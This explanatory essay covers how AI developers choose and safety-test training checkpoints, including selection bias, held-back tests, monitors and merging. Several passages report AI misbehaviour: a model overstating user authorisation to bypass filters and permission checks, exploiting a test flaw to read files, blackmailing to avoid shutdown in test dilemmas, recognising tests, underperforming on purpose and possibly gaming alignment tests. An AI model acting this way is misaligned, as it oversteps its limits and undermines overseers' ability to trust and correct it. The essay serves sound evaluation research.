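In an early, well-documented case, OpenAI tested a near-final checkpoint of o1, released in December 2024, for dangerous capabilities and had outside experts look for problems in it. Later training improved how the model followed instructions and formatted its answers. OpenAI judged these changes small enough for the earlier results on dangerous capabilities to apply, and ran some other safety tests on the released version. xAI also tested a near-final checkpoint of Grok 4 Fast in 2025.

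Using test results from a near-final checkpoint assumes that the last stage of training did not make the model much more dangerous. This can be reasonable when that stage is short and concerns something like formatting. But better instruction-following can raise scores on other tests, because the model makes fewer mistakes in using tools or presenting answers. The near-final result may also be too low if the capability was still rising, as it may have been between the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview that Britain's AI Security Institute tested on simulated cyberattacks.

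A developer can check the assumption by running quick automated tests on both checkpoints. Suppose experts give the near-final checkpoint a score of 70, with a standard error of 3 points, on a test whose threshold is 80. A related automated test shows that the released checkpoint is 1 point better, with a standard error of 2. If changes on the two tests are equally large and their errors are independent, a one-sided 95% upper limit for the released checkpoint is

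70 + 1 + 1.645 × √(3² + 2²) ≈ 76.9

This is below the threshold, so the developer has some reason to use the earlier result. If the experts' score had been 75, the upper limit would be 81.9, so the developer should repeat the expert test. The calculation relies on the automated test, which could miss the change that matters if it covers virology facts and the threat involves planning laboratory work.

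The developer should also publish what training took place between the two checkpoints and repeat at least a few of the expert tasks on the released one. I would want a stronger standard for refusals and other propensities, because they changed in GPT-6.2 Astra by far more than any reasonable margin could cover.

 Developers can rerun most refusal tests automatically, so they have little reason to rely on results from an earlier version.

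Keeping the same weights doesn't guarantee the same abilities either. In 2025, OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for a version of GPT-5 that used extra computing power to follow several lines of reasoning in parallel, and instead treated the ordinary version's results as a strong proxy. That assumption is plausible for refusals, but the extra computing power is meant to make the model better at hard problems, some of which could be dangerous.

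### Can an unreleased checkpoint do harm?

The main objection to testing other checkpoints is that only the released model can harm the public. This is right for a checkpoint that nobody runs and that the developer deletes or keeps secure, but unreleased checkpoints do matter in several other situations.

Employees may use a checkpoint before release, or instead of a released model. In less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored during internal use of Mythos 5.1, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It was trying to complete the user's task. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but it shows that a model can cause problems during testing.

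OpenAI's rules require safeguards for internal use of a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra models with tools, and the monitoring system can alert staff who can stop the work. The company also paused work that didn't yet meet the new requirements. This reply to the objection applies only to checkpoints that staff or automated agents use, which may be only a few of those saved.

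Theft could expose every checkpoint the developer has stored. A thief might prefer a helpful-only snapshot to the released model because the snapshot refuses less, or take an early checkpoint because it behaves worse. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them. Deleting old checkpoints also protects them from theft, but the developer can then no longer test them. The risk is greatest when a capable attacker would value a company's best checkpoints, and it is small when the model is no better than those anyone can download.

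Some developers publish intermediate checkpoints, which is how researchers could study changes during the training of OLMo 3, Apertus and Pythia. The objection fails here because each published checkpoint is a released model, and nobody can recall the copies. The developer should test any checkpoint that might be more dangerous than the final one before publishing it. For a small model with little dangerous ability, a few quick tests may be enough.

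A developer may also return to an earlier checkpoint and train it into a different product. The first product's safety results don't apply to the second, because two models from the same run may not be equally safe. For example, Wen and colleagues post-trained the two OLMo 3 checkpoints identically, but the resulting models differed widely in their resistance to prefilling attacks. Testing the second product before its release mostly solves this problem.

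Finally, fine-tuning can recover an ability that seems to have faded. If a dangerous skill came back as easily as competitive programming did in Wu and colleagues' bug-repair model, a low score on the released model would be misleading. This applies when users can download the weights, when the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, or when someone steals the weights.

In this last case, the developer can look for the ability in the released model itself. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 before publishing the weights of gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the larger of the two models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the fine-tuned model still fell short of the company's "High" risk level. This approach suits open models because an attacker could fine-tune the published weights in the same way.

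Researchers doing a study like this also have to choose a checkpoint. An attacker would keep the most dangerous checkpoint of the fine-tuning run, even if it had become worse at everything else. Researchers who choose by validation loss or a general score could underestimate the worst case. They should choose the checkpoint that scores highest on the dangerous ability, then measure that ability again on fresh questions so that a lucky score doesn't make the danger look greater than it is.

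### Rules on timing and reporting

The first safety frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set intervals for testing models during development. In 2023, OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with improvements in how efficiently a model learns. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase as its threshold the same year, and in 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after each sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set three-month intervals to catch gains from fine-tuning. All three have since revised their frameworks.

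Suppose a new model will use ten times as much effective compute as the last one tested, and its effective compute grows steadily over the training run. The table shows when each of the original intervals would require a test before the run ends.

| Original interval | Tests during the run |
|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | 20%, 40% and 80% of the way through |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 40% |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | 60% |

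Intervals like these make sense for a capability that grows with compute, because they limit how much it can grow between tests. But they are poorly suited to finding a temporary peak, and all of these schedules would probably miss a change as brief as the swings in OLMo 3's arithmetic score.

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for AI agree to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training compute or a stage of development, and to complete a full risk assessment before they put the model on the market. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Neither the code nor the law requires a developer to test every checkpoint or to base its decision on the highest score.

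Reporting rules are useful even when a developer tests only one version. Under STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developers should identify the model versions they tested. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a score belongs to the released model, an earlier checkpoint or a helpful-only version.

Comparisons with older models can be unclear for the same reason. OpenAI warns that its scores for previously launched models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. The apparent improvement from one product to the next could therefore be larger or smaller than that between the versions users first received.

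A checkpoint's name does not always identify what a developer tested. The GPT-6.2 Astra variants that SecureBio tested shared an underlying checkpoint but differed greatly in how often they refused. A useful report would give the checkpoint, the active safeguards and the test date, and explain any differences from the public version.

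## Using safety tests to choose the checkpoint

If a developer tests several checkpoints for safety and picks one because it passed, the pass is weaker evidence of safety than if the test had played no part in the choice. The best of many benchmark scores is usually too high for the same reason.

### Ten chances to pass

Suppose an unsafe checkpoint passes a safety test by luck 10% of the time. If a run produces ten unsafe checkpoints and their luck is independent, the chance that at least one passes is

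1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Now suppose that safe checkpoints always pass, and that the developer initially thinks the run is equally likely to be safe throughout or unsafe throughout. If the developer tests one checkpoint and it passes, the probability that the run is safe rises from 50% to 91%. If the developer knows only that at least one of ten checkpoints passed, the probability rises to 61%.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by reporting how many checkpoints they tested and how many failed. With ten checkpoints, a safe run would produce ten passes and an unsafe one about one, so anyone who saw all ten results could easily tell the two runs apart.

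Selection does less harm when checkpoints really differ in safety. If each one independently had a 50% chance of being safe, a checkpoint that passed would be 91% likely to be safe, however many others had failed. Real runs probably fall between this case and one where the checkpoints are either all safe or all unsafe. Neighbouring checkpoints have had nearly the same training, so a failure at one makes the next more likely to be unsafe, but behaviour can change a lot over longer periods of training.

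### When neighbouring checkpoints are alike

The 65% figure is too high if lucky passes tend to occur together in similar checkpoints. Suppose the ten checkpoints form five pairs, and both members of a pair always get the same result. The chance of at least one lucky pass is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If all ten always get the same result, the chance is 10%.

But checkpoints with nearly identical weights can still get different results, because each test samples new answers. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves at random in 2.3% of scenarios. It has about a 10% chance of passing a 100-scenario test without misbehaving once. If ten near-copies of this model each took the test, or one checkpoint took it ten times, there would be about a 65% chance of at least one pass.

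A longer test makes a lucky pass less likely. With 200 scenarios, the same model would pass only about 1% of the time, and the chance of at least one pass in ten tries would be just under 10%. More scenarios of the same kind won't help if the model misbehaves only in situations that the test leaves out. Every checkpoint would then pass, and passing would not be evidence of safety even if the developer had tested only one checkpoint.

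### Training on a test, adjusting training and choosing a checkpoint

Using a safety test to choose among finished checkpoints weakens the test less than training on it would, because the weights don't change in response to the results. Choosing among ten checkpoints makes a lucky pass at most ten times as likely, however similar the checkpoints are. If an unsafe model passes the test only once in a thousand tries, a pass is still strong evidence of safety after choosing among ten.

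A developer can also use the results to change the training, for example by adding more examples of refusals after a snapshot helps with a harmful request. There is no such limit on how much this can weaken the test. The score would improve whether the change fixed the underlying problem or only the kind of case the test contains.

Training on the test cases, or on close imitations, carries the most risk. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted similar temptations.

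Training on test-like cases lowered the average rate of misaligned behaviour on three such tests from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example answers also reasoned about ethics, and to about 1% with more of this data. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

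The researchers got better results from a dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data improved results on the dilemma tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The model also did better on an older version of the audit. This suggests that a developer can improve a test score by improving the model's behaviour more generally. However, the dilemma tests alone could not have shown the difference between the two datasets.

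Anthropic used the test-like cases in training two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training. Sonnet and Opus differ in other ways, so the test-like data may not be the only cause. Still, anyone choosing between them by their blackmail rates would have seen almost no difference.

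Keeping a test out of the training data doesn't make it fully independent. Kutasov and colleagues used the dilemma tests to compare many versions of their datasets, so the tests influenced which training methods looked best. Their other audits are useful partly because they check that choice.

### The dispute over the Claude 4 system card

In 2025, a pseudonymous critic raised the selection problem in an online discussion of Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which describes how the company tested the models. Anthropic had run the same tests on many snapshots during training and used the results to guide further training. The critic suspected that the company had an unwritten rule to keep going until a checkpoint passed enough tests, then release it. A model chosen this way is certain to pass those tests but may not be aligned.

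According to the critic, an unsafe model could pass because it recognises tests and behaves well in order to be released, or because it has learned to behave well only in the tested situations. The released checkpoint might also have the same bad tendencies as the snapshots that failed, and just be the first to pass by luck. The critic strongly doubted that Claude Opus 4 was secretly plotting, but said that little of this confidence came from the card, since a company that had unknowingly released a deceptive model might have published a very similar document.

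One of the card's two co-authors who replied said the criticism was accurate about how Anthropic handled some ordinary behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, but not about the assessment as a whole. Testers adapted their methods to the model instead of relying on a fixed set of questions, and the company had not iterated very hard against the assessment for this release. The other co-author said Anthropic had continued until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. If results from one test had heavily influenced training, the team put more weight on a different test.

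The second co-author also argued that testing early snapshots made deception easier to catch, because a deceptive Opus 4 would very probably have slipped up at some point in its development, perhaps by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests. This answers the worry about lucky passes well, since it uses the results from all the snapshots, not just the one that passed. It is less reassuring about a tendency that appears late in training or one that the tests never bring out.

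Both co-authors agreed that the assessment was not a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe. The first co-author said Anthropic considered Opus 4 safe to release because the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried.

They also conceded several of the critic's points:

- Adaptive testing only delays the problem. A developer could keep changing the model until its best testers no longer found anything, and many of the same concerns would then apply.
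- The methods would not catch every problem in future models that could hide their intentions. The first co-author was unsure whether they had missed anything important in Opus 4.
- The team had not deliberately kept any test unused until the end.
- The first co-author wished they had investigated and documented the model's ability to underperform on purpose more thoroughly.

The critic was therefore right about the general danger, and the co-authors mostly disagreed about how far it applied to Opus 4. The extent depends on how Anthropic used its tests during training, which the company later described in more detail.

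### How the tests influenced Opus 4's training

In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) wrote that early alignment tests had mainly influenced broad decisions, such as how much training to devote to harmlessness. Such changes seem less likely than training on test cases to teach a model to pass a particular test.

There was one exception. As an experiment, Anthropic created a few dozen reinforcement learning prompts with the same tool that it used for its automated audits. The company gave three reasons for thinking that this had not spoiled the audits:

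- The sample was tiny, and the model's behaviour did not change appreciably even in the narrow areas it covered.
- The auditing tool invents new scenarios as it goes and often tries several approaches, so learning a few cases would not help the model much.
- The team added dozens of new tests after creating the prompts.

These are good reasons to think the prompts did little harm. The influence of the broader decisions is harder to measure because Anthropic can't compare Opus 4 with a version whose developers never saw the early results.

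Tests run after release provide a partial check, since nobody could have used them to choose the checkpoint. Anthropic found that later tests of Opus 4, which used new or improved methods, generally agreed with the original audit. The most concerning new finding was that in long conversations the model could become too affirming towards simulated users with serious delusions. The general agreement makes it less likely that Opus 4 passed the original audit by luck, though Anthropic ran the later tests too, and the new methods may have missed some of the same problems as the old ones.

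Anthropic also had evidence about how often its methods miss a problem, a rate set at 10% in the example above. In two exercises, researchers deliberately trained a model to have a hidden flaw, and methods used in the audit were enough to find it. Two successes are encouraging but too few to estimate the rate well, since methods that missed half of such flaws would still find both 25% of the time.

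### METR's view of the evidence

Anthropic still relies partly on these assessments. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe, widespread, undetected misalignment. The alignment assessment was one of four supporting arguments. The others drew on experience with earlier models, training processes designed to be adversarial, and the particular processes used to train these models.

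METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

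A good assessment result is weak evidence of low risk if the result would be much the same when the risk was high. The review did not isolate the effect of choosing checkpoints by their test results, so it can't show how much of this weakness comes from selection.

The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

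METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and disagreed most about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. One concern was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

### Keeping some tests until the end

One remedy is to hold some tests back until the developer has chosen a checkpoint. In the earlier example, the run was equally likely to be safe throughout or unsafe throughout, and one of ten checkpoints passed the first test. If that checkpoint also passes a second test, the probability that it is safe rises from 61% to 94%, assuming that an unsafe checkpoint again has a 10% chance of passing by luck, independent of the first result.

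Early tests help developers find and fix problems, so holding back every test would be a mistake. For instance, some early snapshots of Opus 4 took on the persona of a deceptive AI from published research transcripts in the training data. Anthropic discovered this during training and largely eliminated it. A developer who found the same problem in a finished model would have fewer ways to fix it.

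It makes more sense to use most tests during training and hold back a few that differ from them. An outside organisation can help by keeping its test cases private. Apollo Research did not share the full details of its Opus 4 tests with Anthropic, so Anthropic could not have trained on the exact cases. But Apollo reported its findings on an early snapshot, and even a general description of a failure can guide further training.

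A held-back test is also less useful if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema points out that Anthropic published little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. It might make the model more careful or have harmless effects, so the 43% doesn't show how many good results were misleading.

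The hardest question, as the 2025 critic also recognised, is what to do when the chosen checkpoint fails the held-back test. The developer will presumably try to fix the problem, and the test then becomes another guide to training. If the developer instead switches to a different checkpoint and runs the same test again, the test becomes another way of choosing a checkpoint.

A safety test is still useful if the developer allows one retry. An unsafe model with a 10% chance of passing would pass at least once in two independent tries 19% of the time. But suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time, and the attempted fix changed nothing. An unsafe model would fail and then pass 9% of the time, compared with 4.75% for a safe one. A failure followed by a pass should therefore make the developer more worried than before either test, unless there is separate evidence that the fix worked.

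After a failure, the developer should look for the cause, address it, and run a different held-back test on the new candidate. This requires several tests in reserve, and good ones are hard to make. If the developer has to reuse a test, it should set a stricter standard. To keep the total chance of a lucky pass at 10% over as many as ten independent tries, the chance on each try would have to be about 1%. In the earlier example, that means using 200 scenarios instead of 100.

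Developers should also publish the failures and explain how they used each test. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company's training just taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks it reports. Outsiders could judge the final passing result much better if the developer listed the tests that influenced training, the checkpoints that failed them and the tests it held back.

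## Methods for choosing when several abilities matter

A developer who cares about several abilities needs a rule for trading one against another. The same scores can lead to different checkpoints under different rules, so choosing a rule is partly a decision about what the model is for. Developers can avoid some trade-offs by keeping several checkpoints or merging them, but both options require more safety testing.

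### Averages, minimums and shortfalls

A weighted average is the simplest rule. In the invented run at the start, it selects D with equal weights and C if long documents count double. Its main drawback is that a big gain in one ability can offset a severe loss in another. It also can never select some balanced checkpoints. Suppose one checkpoint scores 60 and 40 on two abilities, another scores 40 and 60, and a third scores 49 on both. Whatever the weights, one of the first two averages at least 50, so the third is never selected.

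Setting a minimum for each ability guards against severe losses. With minimums of 55 for mathematics, 60 for long documents and 45 for coding, C and D both qualify, and D has the higher average. If the developer raises the long-document minimum to 65, only C qualifies. If the coding minimum also rises to 50, no checkpoint qualifies, so the developer needs a fallback.

*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) gives a rule for choosing a checkpoint when a robot should stop doing certain tasks without getting worse at others. A checkpoint qualifies if the robot succeeds at the unwanted tasks at most 10% of the time and its success on the other tasks has fallen by at most 10 percentage points. Among those, the rule picks the checkpoint with the highest success on the other tasks. If none qualifies, the rule drops only the limit on lost skills. If every checkpoint exceeds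 the 10% limit on unwanted tasks, it picks the one with the lowest success on them. These fallbacks put stopping the unwanted behaviour ahead of keeping useful skills, a priority the researchers set before looking at the held-out results.

Minimum requirements can also rule out a checkpoint with a better score, as they did for *Paritok-4B*. The developers released the only checkpoint that passed all four of their tests on real workloads. The final checkpoint had a fault that the published measures did not show. In one test, raising the compression level by one step made it shorten text less.

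Another rule picks the checkpoint with the smallest worst shortfall. For the invented run, the shortfalls are:

| Checkpoint | Maths | Long documents | Coding | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| E | 1 | 13 | 0 | 13 |

D wins, with a worst shortfall of 7 points. This rule needs no weights, but its result depends on how each ability is scaled. Long-document scores vary by 13 points over the run, while coding scores vary by 24. If the developer divides each shortfall by that ability's range, as Sun and colleagues did in their rule for robots, D's worst value is 7/13, or 0.54, and C's is 9/24, or 0.38, so C wins. Noise can also inflate an ability's best score, which makes the shortfalls on that ability look larger than they are.

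A developer who doesn't want to commit to weights or a scale can discard any checkpoint that another one beats on every ability. B beats A on all three abilities, which leaves B, C, D and E. This set is called the Pareto front. The developer still has to choose from it, and it tends to grow as the developer adds abilities. If a low dangerous-knowledge score counts as a fourth goal, A returns to the set because its score is the lowest.

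### Adding a cap on danger

Now suppose the developer rejects any checkpoint that scores above 40 on dangerous knowledge. Only C, at 41, fails.

| Rule | Choice without the cap | Choice with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | D | D |
| Average with long documents counted twice | C | D |
| Minimums of 55, 60 and 45, then highest average | D | D |
| Smallest worst shortfall, in points | D | D |
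| Smallest worst shortfall, as a share of the range | C | D |
| Not beaten on everything | B, C, D, E | B, D, E |

The cap costs the developer little here. With long documents counted twice, the weighted average drops from 58.75 to 58.0.

A cap limits only what the test measures. A cap on dangerous knowledge would not prevent the developer from choosing D, even if D were better than C at finding software flaws or more likely to deceive its users. A cap also favours checkpoints that score low because they refuse to answer, though testing helpful-only versions reduces this problem.

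Measurement error can also let through a checkpoint whose true score is above the cap. On a 300-question test, a checkpoint with a true score of 42 would score 40 or below about a quarter of the time. The developer can allow for this by lowering the cap on the measured score by a few points, for example to 35, which B and D would still meet.

### A single score for safety and usefulness

Some developers combine safety and usefulness in one number instead. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a monitor, a model that checks each action an AI agent proposes and can allow it, ask a question or stop it. They trained it by reinforcement learning for 500 steps and kept the step with the highest validation score on

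J = recall + utility − 1

Recall is the share of unsafe runs in which the monitor intervened, and utility is the share of safe runs that it left alone. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that ignores its input scores 0. A stricter version counts an intervention only if it comes in time to prevent the harm:

timely J = utility − attack success rate

Here the attack success rate is the share of unsafe runs that the monitor did not stop in time. The two versions gave similar results across 14 monitors, with a correlation of 0.98. The table shows the results for four of them, with J multiplied by 100.

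| Monitor | Attack success | Utility | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.0% | 80.9% | 28.9 |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% | 53.0 |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% | 54.4 |

ShieldAgent and Llama Guard 3 have nearly the same J, but few developers would consider them interchangeable. Ten times as many attacks succeed against Llama Guard 3, while ShieldAgent interrupts about two-thirds of safe runs. Both are finished monitors, but checkpoints can differ in the same way. In a comparison of training methods by Gu and colleagues, one rival method gained utility during training by letting more attacks through, a change that can leave J almost level.

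J gives equal weight to the two error rates, so individual errors count unequally when safe and unsafe runs aren't equally common. If one real run in 1,000 is unsafe, one missed attack lowers J as much as 999 false alarms. That weighting may be reasonable for a monitor that guards against disasters, but too strict for one that catches minor mistakes. A developer with a firm limit on risk can instead cap the attack success rate and choose the most useful checkpoint under that cap.

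### Keeping a checkpoint for each task

A developer who can run several models can use a different checkpoint for each ability. In the invented run, using D for mathematics, B for long documents and E for coding would reduce every shortfall to zero. The average would be 60.7 instead of D's 57.0, although no single model would reach that average.

Researchers have long reported each task's result from the checkpoint that performed best on it. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 language model, describes training one model on many tasks at once, saving a checkpoint every 5,000 steps and choosing the best one for each task. The paper acknowledges that this relaxes the usual aim of one model that does everything.

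Even when the researchers could choose a different checkpoint for each task, training on everything together did worse than fine-tuning separately for each benchmark. It scored 81.4 against 83.3 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and 67.3 against 71.4 on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Choosing a checkpoint for each task therefore didn't make up for the conflicts between tasks. Most of the paper's scores are slightly too high, because the researchers measured them on the same validation sets they used to pick checkpoints. One of those sets had only 56 examples.

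To use several checkpoints in a product, a developer needs a router, a program that decides which model handles each request. Even if the router sends 10% of long-document requests to E by mistake and the rest to B, the average score on them is 0.9 × 68 + 0.1 × 55 = 66.7, still above D's 61. But a request to fix code described in a 300-page manual needs two abilities at once, and C or D might handle it better than either specialist. The developer also has to store and run three models.

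Each of the three checkpoints is now a release candidate and needs its own safety tests. The developer should test each one directly as well as through the router, because an attacker may learn to word requests so that the router sends them to the model that refuses least.

Someone who can use all three checkpoints may also get more dangerous knowledge than any one of them provides. B, D and E score 34%, 33% and 28% on that test. Together they could answer anywhere from 34% of the questions, if B already answers every question that D or E does, to 95%, if no two of them answer the same question. Checkpoints from one run probably overlap a lot, but the gains from temporal sampling suggest that the overlap is incomplete.

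### Merging several checkpoints into one

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define merging as combining the parameters of several networks into a single model without additional training. The simplest method takes a weighted average of the weights:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here θᵢ is the full set of weights of checkpoint i, and wᵢ is its share of the merge.

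A model with a single weight x and a loss of x² illustrates why merging can help. Checkpoints at x = 1 and x = −1 both have a loss of 1, and their average, x = 0, has a loss of 0. Checkpoints at x = 1 and x = 3 have losses of 1 and 9, and their average, x = 2, has a loss of 4, which is better than the average loss of 5 but worse than the better checkpoint's loss. For any bowl-shaped loss like this one, the merged model's loss is no higher than the average of the checkpoints' losses, but it is lower than the best checkpoint's loss only if their errors partly cancel.

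In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested merging at ByteDance on models with up to 200 billion parameters. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, merging raised the score of a 13-billion-parameter model from 31.1% to 36.6% and that of a 100-billion-parameter model from 54.3% to 61.6%. These gains are about 9 and 12 problems, so each is fairly uncertain by itself, but scores also improved on other benchmarks and at other model sizes. The main measure was a weighted average over 16 benchmarks, which could hide a loss on one of them.

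The effect of merging depended heavily on when it was done. Li, Ma and colleagues split one run into two branches, keeping the learning rate constant in one and lowering it in the other. Merged checkpoints from the constant branch were clearly better than either branch at first, and later about as good as the branch with the lower rate. Once the learning rate is very low, neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical and merging them changes little. Very early in training, merging checkpoints that were too far apart made the model worse. Fine-tuning a merged model instead of an ordinary checkpoint did no harm but brought no consistent gain. Merging reduced the sudden swings in OLMo 3 but did not remove them.

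Ordinary merging treats good and bad checkpoints alike. Yu and Choi (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, give more weight to checkpoints with a lower training loss. They first calculate

φ = p^(q^r) / ℓ

where ℓ is the checkpoint's loss, r is its rank (0 for the lowest loss), and p and q are settings with p below 1 and q above 1. Dividing each φ by their sum gives the shares. Suppose three checkpoints have losses of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55. Weighting by 1/ℓ alone gives nearly equal shares of 35%, 33% and 32%. With p = 0.7 and q = 2, the shares are 50%, 34% and 16%.

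The gains were small. On two sets of school mathematics problems, the best merge of a 2-billion-parameter model scored 22.8%, compared with 22.4% for the final checkpoint and 21.7% for the last checkpoint in the merge. Yu and Choi chose the best of many merges using the same tests they reported, so some of the gain is probably luck. When they repeated some tests on different hardware, the last checkpoint in the merge scored 22.3% instead of 21.7%, a bigger difference than the merge's 0.4-point lead over the final checkpoint.

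Their second experiment shows how a combined score can hide a trade-off. The best merge raised an average of two alignment benchmarks from 48.6% to 49.2%. All of the gain came from TruthfulQA, while the score on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises toxic text, fell very slightly.

### Recovering a lost ability by merging

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes using a merge to repair damage from later training. After pretraining SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the developers trained it to handle long documents, then to reason step by step, and then to give answers that people prefer. The last stage improved mathematics, coding and chat, but the model had become worse at RULER, a test of long-document skills. The developers traced this loss mainly to the reasoning stage. The preference data was also limited to 24,000 tokens per example.

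They first averaged the checkpoints from the preference stage. They then merged the result with an earlier checkpoint that was good at long documents, giving the average a weight of 90% and the earlier checkpoint 10%. This brought the RULER score back to the base model's level on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and they released the merged model. Selecting a single checkpoint could not have achieved this, because none from the run had this combination of abilities.

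Giving an earlier checkpoint only a 10% share of the merge was enough to restore the lost ability to handle long documents. If scores changed in proportion to the shares, the merge would have recovered about a tenth of the difference. This makes a merged model's other abilities hard to predict. A small share of an early checkpoint might also bring back a dangerous skill or weaken the model's refusals. The SmolLM3 report doesn't compare refusals before and after the merge.

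A merged model is therefore a new model and needs its own safety tests. In the invented run, B and D score 34 and 33 on dangerous knowledge, but a merge of the two could score higher than both. An increase of 7 points over B, the same size as the larger ByteDance model's gain in programming, would bring the score to 41, which is over the cap. The developer should run the tests after the last merge, since even a small change in each checkpoint's share produces different weights.

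### The cost of testing many checkpoints

All of these rules need scores, and scores for many abilities are expensive. With 30 checkpoints and 20 tests of 500 questions each, the developer has to generate

30 × 20 × 500 = 300,000 answers

A cheaper plan is to screen every checkpoint with 50 questions per test and then retest the best five in full:

30 × 20 × 50 + 5 × 20 × 500 = 30,000 + 50,000 = 80,000 answers

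This saves 73% of the work. The full tests should use fresh questions. Small screening tests can work reasonably well for a single ability. In the mathematics runs studied by Chang and colleagues, choosing a checkpoint with 32 questions was only slightly worse than using about 300. Using agreement between checkpoints would save the developer from writing an answer key, but every checkpoint would still have to answer the questions.

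Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, avoid extra answers altogether by reusing the training log. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and the log records their rewards and probabilities. For each checkpoint, the method looks at the last 100 steps, finds the questions on which the model was least certain and averages the rewards on those:

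score = average reward on the most uncertain p% of recent questions

This method keeps the checkpoint with the highest score. The idea is that success on hard questions is a better sign of general skill than success on easy ones. Across three small models, three training sets and four mathematics benchmarks, the method was best or tied for best in 20 of 36 comparisons, while keeping the final checkpoint was best or tied for best in 7.

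The evidence is still limited. The models had at most about a billion parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues tuned p on one of the four benchmarks. With eight questions per step and p set to 3%, each score is based on only 24 questions, which differ between checkpoints. The method also relies on the training reward, so a model that exploits a loophole could score well. The most important limitation for a developer with several goals is that the log covers only the abilities that the training rewards. It could help shortlist checkpoints for mathematics, but it contains no information about dangerous knowledge that never came up in training.

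Screening can miss a brief peak in a single ability. Suppose one checkpoint scores 10 points higher than its neighbours on one of the 20 tests and the same on the rest. Its average is then only half a point higher than theirs. With 50 questions per test and accuracy near 60%, the noise specific to each checkpoint's average is about 0.8 points, even if the checkpoints share three-quarters of their error variance, so the checkpoint could easily miss the top five. Screening also misses any peak that rises and falls between two saved checkpoints, because no checkpoint was saved during it.

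This matters most for dangerous abilities, because a shortlist of the best general scores may leave out the most dangerous checkpoint. If two of the 20 tests measure dangerous abilities, the developer can run those two in full on all 30 checkpoints and use screening only for the other 18 tests. That takes 30,000 answers for the dangerous abilities and 72,000 for the rest. The total of 102,000 is about a third of the number needed to run every test in full on every checkpoint.
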